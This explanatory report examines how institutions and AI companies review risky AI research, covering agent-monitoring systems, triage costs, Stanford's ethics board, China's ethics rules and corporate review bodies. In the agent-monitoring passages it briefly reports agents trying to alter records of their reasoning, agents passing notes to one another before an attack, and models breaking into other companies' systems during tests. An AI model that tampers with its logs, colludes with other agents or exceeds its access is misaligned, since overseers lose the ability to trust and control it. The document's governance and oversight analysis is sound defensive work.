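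Acting when a hazard cannot be ruled out is a good rule for any institution, because certainty may take weeks. But OpenAI had to work out much of its response at the time. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had noted in April 2025 that the company had not yet said what it would do about Critical capabilities. An institution should write down what it will do at each tier before any project reaches that tier.

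Other companies' frameworks have similar gaps. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision. It recommended that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make their thresholds measurable, and that OpenAI assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use rather than after. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so its grades do not reflect OpenAI's changes in August.

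Anthropic's rules on internal models also have a timing problem, because the required analysis can come after weeks of use. The company must publish it within 30 days of determining that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also covers a review before internal deployment, which is the better time to require approval.

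### When agents do the research

A screening form describes what people plan to do. When AI agents carry out much of a project, they choose many of the steps themselves, and no person reads every one. An agent told to raise a test score might download a program, train a smaller model or look for the answers on another server. The institution therefore has to screen both the plan and the agent's actions during the work.

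Before August 2026, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployments and its most advanced reinforcement learning, and did not monitor every training run or other use of a model with tools. The new system works much like triage for projects, with simple detectors checking the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and passing anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern.

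If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This default is better than that of many paper procedures, which let a project continue until someone reads its form. Still, close to an hour could pass before anyone stops the agent, which is long enough to copy a great deal of data. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored.

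Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behavior by people or models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as a goal.

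This monitoring relies heavily on AI to check AI. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of GovAI called the AI tools that investigators used on agents' records "super, super unreliable." His colleague Sam Manning said that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to alter the transcripts of their reasoning. An institution should therefore store its logs where agents cannot change them and have people read a sample.

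Chan also warned that companies often run models internally with safeguards off. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged doing this in tests where their models broke into other companies' systems. Switching off a safeguard should reopen a review, just as adding a tool does. A small institute cannot build a monitoring system like OpenAI's, but it can deny its agents internet access by default and require a person to approve each exception.

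### What triage costs and what it misses

Suppose an institution runs 400 projects a year, and 20 of them carry a serious hazard. Its screening form catches 80 percent of these and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 380. Reviewers then receive 16 hazardous projects and 38 others, while four hazardous projects go ahead without review. Each review takes six hours. For simplicity, assume the reviewers recognize every serious hazard in the projects they receive.

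| Approach | Projects reviewed | Reviewer hours | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 400 | 2,400 | 20 |
| Use the form | 54 | 324 | 16 |
| Use the form and check 10% of unflagged projects | 89 | 534 | 16.4 on average |
| Use a broader form | 94 | 564 | 18 |

Screening with the form identifies four-fifths of the hazards in less than a seventh of the reviewing time. That doesn't include the 100 hours researchers would need to fill in 400 forms at 15 minutes each. About 70 percent of the flagged projects are false alarms, and reviewers who see mostly harmless projects may start to approve them without much thought.

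The random check covers 35 of the 346 unflagged projects and takes 210 hours. Since only four of the 346 are hazardous, it finds an average of 0.4 hazardous projects a year, or about one for every 520 hours, compared with one for every 20 hours using the form. The random check would find nothing in about two years out of three.

The broader form in the table catches 90 percent of hazardous projects but wrongly flags 20 percent of the rest. It costs slightly more than adding the random check and finds two more hazards a year than the original form. If an institution knows how to improve its form that much, it should do so before adding the random check.

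The random check is useful instead for testing the 80 percent figure, which is an assumption. An institution can only learn its own figure by examining projects that the form did not flag. One year's check provides little evidence, because even if 20 of the unflagged projects were hazardous, a sample of 35 would contain none of them about one year in nine. The institution could combine several years of results. Alternatively, it could spend one hour on each sampled project and the full six hours only on those that look worrying, which would take little more than 35 hours in total but miss some hazards.

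### How triage goes wrong

The people who fill in the form usually want to start work, so they may understate the hazards. If the form then catches only half of the hazardous projects, ten will go ahead without review. The reviewers' workload will also fall from 324 hours to 288, which managers may mistake for an improvement. Staff can reduce the problem by checking some answers against computing records and asking someone outside the group to sign the form.

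Companies that test their own models have the same problem. In a 2024 review, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had left out basic ways of bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer (Anthropic, 2026, log of policy updates). These omissions can make a model look safer than it is, although Anthropic judged the risk in these cases to be low. In February 2026 it acknowledged that showing a model had not reached its threshold for automated research at the time required assessments "more subjective than we would like."

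Reviewers can also miss a hazard when the work is split across projects. One student collects examples of software flaws, another trains a model to write code that triggers them, and a third builds an agent that scans networks. Each project might get a low tier, even though together they make a system that can attack networks automatically. The students may not be trying to avoid review, since grants and dissertations routinely divide work this way. The question about related projects helps only if staff then rate the projects together. Someone should also read all the forms from each research group together once or twice a year.

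Agents can split up work in the same way, so that each action is harmless on its own. OpenAI built a monitor that follows a long-running agent's work from start to finish and can pause it and alert the user. But watching each agent separately may not be enough. Gioino reports that OpenAI's agents had passed notes to one another for months before the Hugging Face attack, so monitors also need to connect the records of agents that can communicate.

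Some risks grow after approval even when the team sticks to its plan. A model may gain an unexpected ability during training, or someone elsewhere may release a tool that makes a previously harmless dataset useful to criminals. Review triggers based on changes to the project would miss these risks, so approvals in the upper tiers should expire, perhaps after six months. Researchers can also write on the form how well they expect their model to perform, and report back if it does much better. The student with the bug-finding model might have predicted that it would spot common programming errors. If it then produced a working attack, the review would reopen.

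## Running a review board at a university or institute

After triage sends a project to the full board, people from several fields have to read it and agree with the researchers on what should change. Stanford University has done this for AI research since 2020 through its Ethics and Society Review, a faculty board that considers a project's possible effects on society, which IRBs leave out. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) does not release grant money until the researchers have completed the review.

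### From the statement to the grant money

Researchers submit a statement of risks, usually about a page long, with their grant proposal. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the statement's two parts. In the first, researchers describe the risks to the society their work is aimed at, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. In the second, they name principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies them. The board added the second part because early applicants tended to list a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

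The Stanford Ethics and Society Review's instructions for applicants, *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, include worked examples. In one, a team developing sensing algorithms worries that employers or authoritarian governments might use them for surveillance. On the principle that the people being sensed should have control, the team commits to running the algorithm and keeping all the data on the user's own device. Applicants should leave out risks to the people in their study, which the IRB reviews.

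HAI first judges the proposals on academic merit and forwards only those it would like to fund, so the board spends no time on projects that would be rejected anyway. At least two panelists read each proposal, one from its broad field and one with a different perspective. The early panels drew on nine departments, including anthropology, computer science, medicine and philosophy. Each panelist scores the project from 1 (no concern) to 5 (very concerned) and writes comments. The panel then meets to discuss the projects with the highest scores and decides which projects to recommend immediately and which need a reply from the team first.

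Every team receives the comments. The readers stay anonymous in this round, and a chair handles any further exchange, which protects relations between colleagues. A team that has to reply can write back or meet the chair, who passes its answer to the readers. The exchange takes one to two weeks, according to the Stanford board's website, *Ethics & Society Review*. The board then sends HAI its recommendation, and HAI releases the money. If the board and the researchers cannot agree, HAI's leaders decide.

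### Three projects under review

Six professors applied for a large grant to build AI tutors and test them in schools. The panel asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers, and whose data the team would collect. The team also planned to reward the system for keeping students engaged over the long term. The panel was concerned that the system might learn to concentrate on students likely to stay anyway and neglect those at risk of dropping out, who often come from poorer families.

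The team promised to design every tool for a classroom with a teacher present and to test it with diverse groups of students. It promised less on the reward problem, saying this was one of the questions it hoped to answer and that it would consult experts on educational equity throughout. The panel accepted all three replies.

In another project, researchers in medicine and electrical engineering wanted to measure people's stress at work. They knew that an oppressive employer could misuse the technology, but in their statement they said only that they would take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. The researchers' next answer addressed how they would protect their own data, but not what might happen once a company sold the product. They eventually agreed to explain the privacy features of their design, and why these mattered, in every paper from the project. The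 agreement cannot bind a company that copies the method, but the researchers control what they publish.

The board was more lenient with a project that used remote sensing to study sustainability. The team acknowledged that authoritarian states might use its models for mass surveillance, but thought those states already had better data. The panelists objected that this was an assumption, and that naming a misuse does nothing to prevent it. They sent these comments to the team and passed the project without asking for a reply.

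### The first-year evaluation

In its first year the board reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked all six large teams and ten of the seed teams (29 percent) to reply, and three seed teams went through more than one round. It eventually recommended all 41, although at least one panelist had wanted to veto several.

Bernstein and colleagues sorted the risks in the 35 seed proposals into 14 categories. For the panelists, they counted only risks that the researchers had not already raised. These were the most common:

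| Risk | Raised by researchers | Added by panelists |
|---|---|---|
| Some groups missing from the data or the intended users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for the IRB, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
| Affected people left out of design and deployment | 13 | 8 |
| Dual use | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

Panelists added at least one new risk in 26 of the 35 projects, including 18 of the 25 that passed without a reply. This is better evidence than the researchers' opinions of the process because it comes from the documents themselves. It shows that colleagues from other departments often raise a risk the team has not written down, although one engineer told interviewers that the team had already thought of most of the panel's points. Panelists suggested remedies much less often. Bernstein and colleagues recorded only six instances of panelists suggesting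 a specific way to reduce a risk and two of panelists naming a possible collaborator.

Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the review again, though 37 percent of those who did not have to reply to the panel would repeat it only if HAI required it. Fifty-eight percent said the review had influenced the design of their project. The board's website gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 37 to 77 percent for this figure, so it is unclear whether most researchers would say the same.

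Interviews with 16 researchers from 15 of the projects suggest that "influenced" often meant a modest effect. Four could name a concrete change to their research. One of them, an engineer working on buildings and well-being, had reorganized the whole project around privacy. Six others were too early in their projects to name a change but expected one. Five saw no effect, and the last said the panel's comments might have helped if the team had not already collected its data.

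Nobody measured how these researchers behaved before the review, and there was no comparison group. Some had applied to HAI because they liked the idea of an ethics review, so they may have been more receptive than their colleagues. All the researchers worked at one university. The board's founders also wrote the evaluation, although they brought in outside researchers for the interviews. Even a perfect survey of changes in plans could not show whether the projects went on to do less harm.

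### The board after five years

By November 2024 the board had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million in AI research funds. Stanford HAI (2024) gave these figures in a submission to the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research. Bias came up in 80 percent of HAI's projects, deliberate misuse in 61 percent and worsening inequality in 60 percent. In the first year, researchers or panelists had raised dual use in at most 18 of the 35 seed projects, or 51 percent. Misuse may have become a more common concern, but the team changed its categories in the meantime. The submission has no new survey or comparison group, so most of the evidence on whether the review changes projects still comes from the first year.

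One case in the submission is closer than the others to the hazards of advanced AI. Researchers planned an algorithm to predict the toxicity of new chemicals. While reading the examples in the board's instructions, they realized that somebody could use it to design poisons. They promised to publicize the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted them to do more. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and voluntarily went back to the board.

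The board had no ready answer either, and began work on a framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in November 2024. Hadly reports that the framework includes ways to stop a project when its risks outweigh its benefits.

HAI still requires the review as a condition of funding. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for proposals with an August deadline, offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000 and requires a one-page statement from each applicant. It also lists the board's recommendations among the selection criteria. An engineer interviewed after the first year had worried about a similar arrangement, in which a single score would combine scientific merit and social good. Judging the two separately makes it easier to tell a researcher why a proposal failed.

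A grant condition covers only people who apply for the grant. The student with the bug-finding model might be working on a supervisor's older grant from another funder, and then the board would never see the project. Researchers can ask for a review outside the grant process, and The Stanford Daily reports that some have, but a student who sees only a good test score has no reason to ask.

### Choosing members and paying for their time

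Two readers from different fields can still miss a hazard that neither understands. The Stanford panel's published list of interests includes AI and robotics but not computer security. None of the 14 risk categories covers a model that gains a dangerous ability during training or an agent that escapes its operators' control. A board that expects to review work on advanced models should have a voting security specialist and a list of outside experts to consult on rarer subjects.

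Panelists also have to accept correction. They asked one earth scientist how the team would share its sea-level findings with nearby Indigenous communities. The scientist replied that living close to an ice sheet does not make a community's sea level rise more, and the panel dropped the question. The scientist appreciated this and contrasted it with having to invent an answer for a form. A board can safely give way like this only if one of its readers knows the field well enough to judge whether an explanation is sound or merely convenient.

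In its first year, Stanford's panel included no members of the communities that the research might affect, which Bernstein and colleagues call an obvious limitation. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that ethics committees include such people. A board could include them project by project, for example by asking two schoolteachers to comment on the AI tutors.

Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid when reviewers and applicants work at the same institution. Anonymous comments help, but Stanford's process has another conflict because the leaders who settle deadlocks run the institute that has already chosen the project for funding. A university could instead ask a senior official outside the funding program to settle deadlocks together with someone from another university.

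In the European Union's Horizon 2020 research program, applicants filled in a checklist of ethical issues, and after the scientific evaluation two or more independent outside experts screened many of the proposals, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. An institute with thirty staff should probably also use outside reviewers, by exchanging reviewers with another institute.

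Panelists also need enough time to read the proposals. Stanford's panel had 15 members and two readers for each of 41 proposals, so each member would have read five or six. At 400 proposals a year, each would have to read about 53. Bernstein and colleagues think a first screening by staff or postdoctoral researchers could halve the number that reach the faculty, but about 27 proposals each is still a lot of unpaid work on top of a normal job.

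*Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 people who work with AI and covers eight boards, most in health and finance. Five relied on volunteers. Two of the people describing these boards said they had more volunteers than they needed, but another had trouble getting reviews on time because members put their main jobs first. The other three boards made reviewing part of certain people's jobs. This is also the safer choice for a university, which can reduce a professor's teaching in exchange. Boards with 12 or more members sometimes gave each review to a subcommittee of three or four.

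### Advice, veto and academic freedom

Three of the eight boards had no power to decide anything. One of the others needed a majority, one needed unanimity, two approved projects by consensus, and one left the decision to its co-chairs.

The voting rule can greatly change how many harmless and dangerous projects a board stops. Suppose five members vote independently, and each has a 10 percent chance of objecting to a harmless project. If one objection is enough to block a project, the board will stop 41 percent of harmless projects (1 − 0.9⁵). If blocking requires a majority, it will stop about 1 percent. If each member has only a 30 percent chance of recognizing the danger in a dangerous project, the board will stop it 83 percent of the time under the single-objection rule (1 − 0.7⁵), but only 16 percent of the time under majority rule.

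A specialist can often persuade the other board members through discussion, but under majority rule the only person who understands an attack can still be outvoted. A reasonable compromise is to let a single objection force a full discussion but require a majority to refuse approval. For irreversible steps, such as releasing a model's weights, one objection should also hold the release until an outside expert has examined it.

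Stanford's board cannot refuse a grant, but as a last resort it can recommend that HAI not fund a project. Most surveyed researchers thought the board should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, and none disagreed more than slightly. But the board had recommended all of their projects for funding. The survey did not include researchers who lost a grant or never applied because of the review, and they would have the most reason to object.

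A board that can withhold money can influence what people study, which raises concerns about academic freedom. Several engineers in the interviews were uneasy about this influence. One argued that ethical concerns about where a line of research might lead make it more important to investigate. Another would stop research only if it was clearly harming people, not because of what it might become.

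Bernstein and colleagues reply that the review does not threaten academic freedom because researchers can look for money elsewhere. This is a fair answer for a $75,000 seed grant at a rich university. They admit that it gets weaker as more funders adopt the same condition, and it does not help someone whose whole field depends on one funder. They also suggest that a board publish the principles it applies.

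It would help to limit what a review board may refuse. The board should mostly set conditions on how researchers do the work and what they release. It should turn down a topic only when no version of the project would be acceptable, and it should give its reasons in writing. For example, a group could study how language models write attack code if it used an isolated machine and kept the weights private. The board could not refuse a study because its findings might embarrass the university or offend a donor. A researcher who may not release a model would still lose some freedom to publish, but these limits would tie the restriction to the danger of the work.

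A researcher whose project is refused also needs a way to appeal to people who took no part in the first decision. They should have a deadline for deciding the appeal, because delay alone can end a one-year project.

### Timing, delay and basic research

Stanford holds its review before it releases grant money, when a team can still change its data, partners and methods. Later comments are harder to act on, as with the researcher who had already collected the data. Early review also adds little delay if it fits between merit review and the announcement of the grants. HAI had to build extra time into its schedule, but one or two weeks is short compared with the time most funding decisions take.

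Early review also involves guesswork. Six of the 16 interviewees could not yet say what would change in their projects, and a mathematician with a new training method may have no idea who will use it in five years. Critics can reasonably call a review of such work speculation, so the board should ask about decisions the team will face, such as whether to publish its code and who will get the trained model. The toxicity researchers only had to notice that a tool that predicts which chemicals are poisonous can also help someone look for poisons; they did not need to predict a particular crime.

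Many uses will still be unforeseen, so a board should review a risky project more than once. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that review before a study has become a box-ticking exercise for some researchers, and propose adding a review afterward. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests several reviews for high-risk AI research, such as one at data collection and another at publication.

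For AI, a review before publication or release is more useful than one after the project ends, when a model may already be on thousands of computers. Stanford planned to ask for updates in researchers' annual grant reports. HAI's 2026 seed grants last one year, and under the call a report is due thirty days after the project ends. If the bug-finding model had been built under one of these grants, the report would come long after the Friday when the group put the model online.

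### China's ethics review rules

In China, the duty to review comes from the government. Geopolitechs reports that general rules on ethics review in science and technology took effect on December 1, 2023. Article 4, as translated in ETO AGORA's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, covers universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies. Those working in fields such as life sciences, medicine and AI must set up an ethics committee if their research involves ethically sensitive areas. Others may set one up if they need it.

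Ten Chinese government departments issued more detailed rules for AI in April 2026, also on a trial basis. The rules cover AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) contains a full translation, including the review procedure. An institution that has no ethics committee, or whose committee is unable to do the review, must use an outside service center.

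The head of a project applies with a plan covering the algorithms, data sources, funding and expected users. The application must also assess the risks and explain what the team will do in an emergency. At least five committee members must attend the meeting, including experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. Outside advisers may speak but not vote.

The committee considers whether the project benefits people, treats them fairly and protects their privacy. It checks whether users can control the system and understand how it works, and whether logs would let someone trace what went wrong. It has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse it, with extensions for complex cases. A researcher who disagrees has three working days to appeal to the same committee.

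Projects with no more than everyday risk can go to two members instead of the full committee. If either member has a negative opinion, there are doubts, or the two disagree, the project moves to the full committee. This is close to the voting compromise suggested above, and institutions anywhere could copy it.

Three kinds of work need a second review by experts whom the government selects. China Electronics News lists them:

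- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behavior, emotions or health
- models and applications that can mobilize public opinion or guide social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at risk

The second review can take another 30 days, so a project on the list may wait two months before it starts. Work that already needs government registration or approval can skip the second review if that process covers ethics. In a public emergency, a committee should usually finish its review within 72 hours, according to the translation in *Chinese Government on AI Ethics* (2026).

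Committees must usually review approved projects again within 12 months, or within six if the project is on the list, and they can suspend or end projects. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) notes that the rules contain no penalties of their own and rely on existing laws. The government is still working out how to apply the rules. MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026) reports that a six-month pilot began on June 1 in provinces that host national AI pilot zones. On that schedule, it ended around the beginning of December.

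The three categories cover the government's concerns better than they cover the full range of hazards. The bug-finding model does not clearly fit any of them, although a local committee would probably have to review it as a risk to public order. A committee could also cite "public order" to stop a study that the authorities merely dislike. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the 2025 draft, describes one aim of the review as protecting the social order led by the Communist Party. Researchers in China cannot avoid the review by finding another funder, so Stanford's answer to the academic freedom objection does not work there.

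### Six problems from 2022

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* found six problems with how research ethics committees handle AI. It drew on earlier studies, workshops with 42 people from AI and data science institutions, and eight interviews. China's rules address all six problems in some way, though often only on paper.

| Problem in 2022 | Response in China's 2026 rules | What remains |
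|---|---|---|
| Too little money, expertise and training | Institutions must give committees staff, offices and funding | The rules set no minimum amount |
| Principles made for medical research do not fit AI | Criteria cover bias, control and the tracing of errors | The US Common Rule still tells IRBs to ignore long-range effects |
| Principles for AI are new, and committees apply them unevenly | One national set of criteria | The criteria are broad, so committees may still disagree |
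| Partners in a joint project each review it by different standards | Institutions may accept one another's reviews | Acceptance is optional |
| Some harms appear only after the review | Follow-up reviews every six or 12 months | A model can change within days |
| Company committees work in secret | Institutions register committees and report on them to the government every year | A report to the government need not become public |

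Stanford had dealt with part of this list before 2022. Its board judges harm to society directly and gives researchers a template with examples. HAI also makes a statement on societal impact a condition of a grant, as the Ada Lovelace Institute asks funders to do. A shortage of paid time is harder for a single board to solve, and the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted funders to pay for staff and outside experts.

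Secrecy is a problem at universities as well as companies. Stanford shows applicants some earlier statements as examples, but only inside the university, because the researchers who wrote them did not want them public. Their reluctance is understandable when a statement explains how to misuse an unpublished idea. A board could still publish a yearly list of its decisions that gives a sentence on each risk and condition but leaves out names and dangerous details.

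The board could be more open with the researchers themselves without any downside. One engineer complained that the panel's comments didn't show how serious it thought each issue was. The panelists had scored every project from 1 to 5 for concern, but the board did not share the scores.

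## Review bodies inside AI companies

Stanford's board has influence because researchers need money that the university controls. An AI company funds its own research, so a model gets a review before launch only if a law requires one or the executives have set one up. The reviewers usually work for those executives. If a company had built the bug-finding model and was about to launch it, someone who knew about the working attack would have to reach someone who could overrule the executive in charge.

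### Four layers

Many banks and insurers divide responsibility for risk among three "lines of defense". Jonas Schuett of GovAI adapted the scheme to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). The teams that build and run a system form the first line. Specialists who set limits on risk and question the builders form the second line. The third line is internal audit, a unit independent of the other two that checks whether controls work. The board of directors sits above all three.

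The team that builds a model sees everything first, including the failed tests that never reach a report, and it can hold the model back. But executives appoint the team's managers and usually judge them by what they ship, so a company can't rely on these managers to hold models back often.

Executives appoint the risk team and the committee it reports to. The committee sees test results and whatever else the developers write down. In most cases it can only make a recommendation to an executive, who makes the decision.

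The head of internal audit should report to the board and be appointed only with its approval. Auditors can ask for any record, but they mostly examine procedures, often months after the fact, and they don't stop launches. They can tell the board if executives keep ignoring the committee's advice.

Shareholders normally elect the board, though OpenAI and Anthropic have unusual arrangements. The board can stop any launch and dismiss the chief executive, but it meets only a few times a year and depends on management for most of its information. Review bodies with more power to stop a launch therefore tend to have less direct access to the evidence.

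More layers of review help only if they don't all rely on the same information. Suppose each of three layers would catch 70 percent of dangerous launches. If they examined the evidence separately, together they would miss 2.7 percent (0.3³). But if the second and third layers only read a summary by the builders, and the builders leave out the danger 30 percent of the time, the company will miss at least 30 percent. A risk team should be able to run its own tests, and the board should be able to call in a member of that team without an executive present.

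### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

OpenAI's main review body is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company. According to OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, the group can recommend approving a deployment, testing further or strengthening the protections. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, appoints the group's members and can accept or reject its advice.

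The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove the leadership's power to override the group. The group's decisions would then be formally binding, but its members' jobs would still depend on the executives they had refused. It might be more effective to let executives override the group only if they give the board written reasons several days before the launch. This would leave the decision with someone accountable for the whole company and give the directors time to reverse it.

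OpenAI announced a board committee, the Safety and Security Committee, in May 2024, and OpenAI (2025) described its role as overseeing major model releases. The Decoder reported that Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair the committee and that it could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that the committee would be able to halt a release even if the release met the company's own risk thresholds.

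The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, which gives it more distance from sales than a committee of executives would have. It is still a small group of part-time directors, and it can halt a launch only if it hears about it in time.

Two documents determine which models these bodies review. The voluntary Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with laws in California and the EU, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. But it mainly applies to released models, and covers internal deployment only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around oversight.

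The voluntary document is stricter about internal use. For example, a model that OpenAI rates High for cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misbehavior before large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the company's safeguards by stage. During research, models stay in isolated environments. During internal deployment, staff test the models' alignment (whether they behave as intended) and closely monitor their behavior. At release, the company adds protection against misuse by large numbers of customers.

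These stages suit a company whose models can do damage before they have any customers. However, *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the safeguards at each stage, and these don't determine who can stop the work. A security engineer who thinks an internal model is too dangerous for other teams to use needs to know which executive or committee can withdraw it that day.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

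Under the 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, decided together whether a model's safeguards were adequate. Before going ahead, they had to show their decision and the evidence for it to the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, became responsible scaling officer in October 2024.

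Naming an officer makes it clear who is responsible, which a committee can obscure. A cofounder also has enough standing to argue with a chief executive, but has a large personal stake in the company's success.

The trust is meant to be independent of Anthropic, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic designed the trust to eventually elect a majority of the board. The trust's main power is choosing directors, and it does not review models. Choosing directors could change how the company behaves over several years but would be of little use on the day of a launch. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

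Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework calls for a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, a warning level set below the dangerous one. "Appropriate" governance bodies then review and approve the plan. The framework gives three examples: the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council. This wording does not specify which of them has final authority. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found it unclear which body could halt a deployment independently of the executives, and recommended that the company appoint an executive risk officer.

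Meta's February 2025 Frontier AI Framework described the simplest process. Internal and outside experts assess a model, and senior decision-makers then approve it, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. There is no separate review body. The framework makes clear who decides, but a reviewer who disagrees has no one else to appeal to within the process. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so the directors also serve with his consent.

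| Body | Advises or decides | Internal deployment | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Advises; leadership decides | Covered for some high-risk models | Test results and risk ratings, in documents released with models |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Oversees; can halt a release | Oversees safety rules, but its clearest power concerns releases | Its existence and powers, but no regular record of decisions |
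| Anthropic: chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Decide | Covered, partly through reports after use has begun | Risk reports, with some parts removed |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects directors | No direct role | Its choice of directors |
| Google DeepMind: councils | Review and approve response plans | Covered for some risks in later versions of the framework | Test results, but not the councils' deliberations |
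| Meta: senior decision-makers | Decide | Covered for the most severe risks during development | Test results for some models |

The last column shows a weakness all four companies share. Outsiders can often see a model's scores, but not whether anyone on a committee objected or how an executive responded. A company could publish how many times each year its executives rejected their reviewers' advice, and this would reveal no trade secrets. If the number were always zero, outsiders would still have to find out whether executives were following the advice or reviewers had stopped objecting.

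The Future of Life Institute's outside reviewers gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI, now part of SpaceX, an F. The grades also cover company structure and whistleblower protections, so they are only a rough guide to review bodies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute campaigns on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns.

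### Designing an ethics board

Some companies have added an ethics board that includes outsiders. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides the design into five choices: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making process (including whether decisions are binding) and resources. It sets out options for each choice and doesn't recommend a single design.

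A review board can be part of the company or legally separate from it. A company can more easily share secret test results with an internal board, but its executives can also dissolve that board. An external board has its own legal identity and, ideally, money that the company cannot take back. Meta, for example, funds its external Oversight Board through a trust, and the board makes binding decisions on whether particular posts stay on Facebook and Instagram.

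Meta's Oversight Board shows that a large company can let outsiders overrule it. But restoring or deleting a post costs Meta little, while a decision on a new AI model could be worth billions of dollars. A board for AI models would also need access to the models, and directors may hesitate to hand over a decision for which they are legally responsible. A narrow veto is easier to defend. A contract or the company's charter could let an external board block a model's release only in a few named categories of severe risk, and only for a fixed period unless the directors agree to extend it.

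Choosing members involves a similar trade-off between knowledge and independence. Employees understand the systems but have careers to protect. Outsiders can speak more freely, but a professor who visits four times a year may not know which test results to ask for. A mix makes sense if the outsiders have enough votes to affect decisions and some paid staff of their own.

A badly prepared board can fail quickly, as Google's did in 2019. On March 26 the company announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. More than 2,000 employees soon signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her past statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti,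 declined to serve. Google dissolved the council on April 4, nine days after announcing it.

People often remember this as a dispute about one member, and Google could have avoided some of it by consulting its staff before choosing anyone. The council's design was also weaker than the dispute suggests. It could only advise, and with a handful of meetings a year it could not have followed any one product closely. Google could end it with a blog post because the council was not a separate legal body and had no agreement protecting it.

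### Reviews that companies skipped or overruled

Few cases have become public, and most of those did because staff or board members disclosed them. They are therefore weak evidence of how often such cases occur.

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India. A joint OpenAI and Microsoft safety board was supposed to approve such tests, but Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* in June 2024 that it had not approved this one. Microsoft first denied using the model, then confirmed that it had and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

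Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the breach from an employee in a hallway, after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. Hagey also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told the board that the joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. When Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof, it turned out that the safety board had approved only one.

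The joint safety board could approve or refuse launches, which is more power than most review bodies have. It failed because the software did not block launches that lacked its approval, and the directors could learn of such launches only from the executives. A technical gate would have helped with the first problem, such as a deployment system that blocks public access to a new model until the review body enters its approval. To address the second problem, the review body needs a direct line to the directors.

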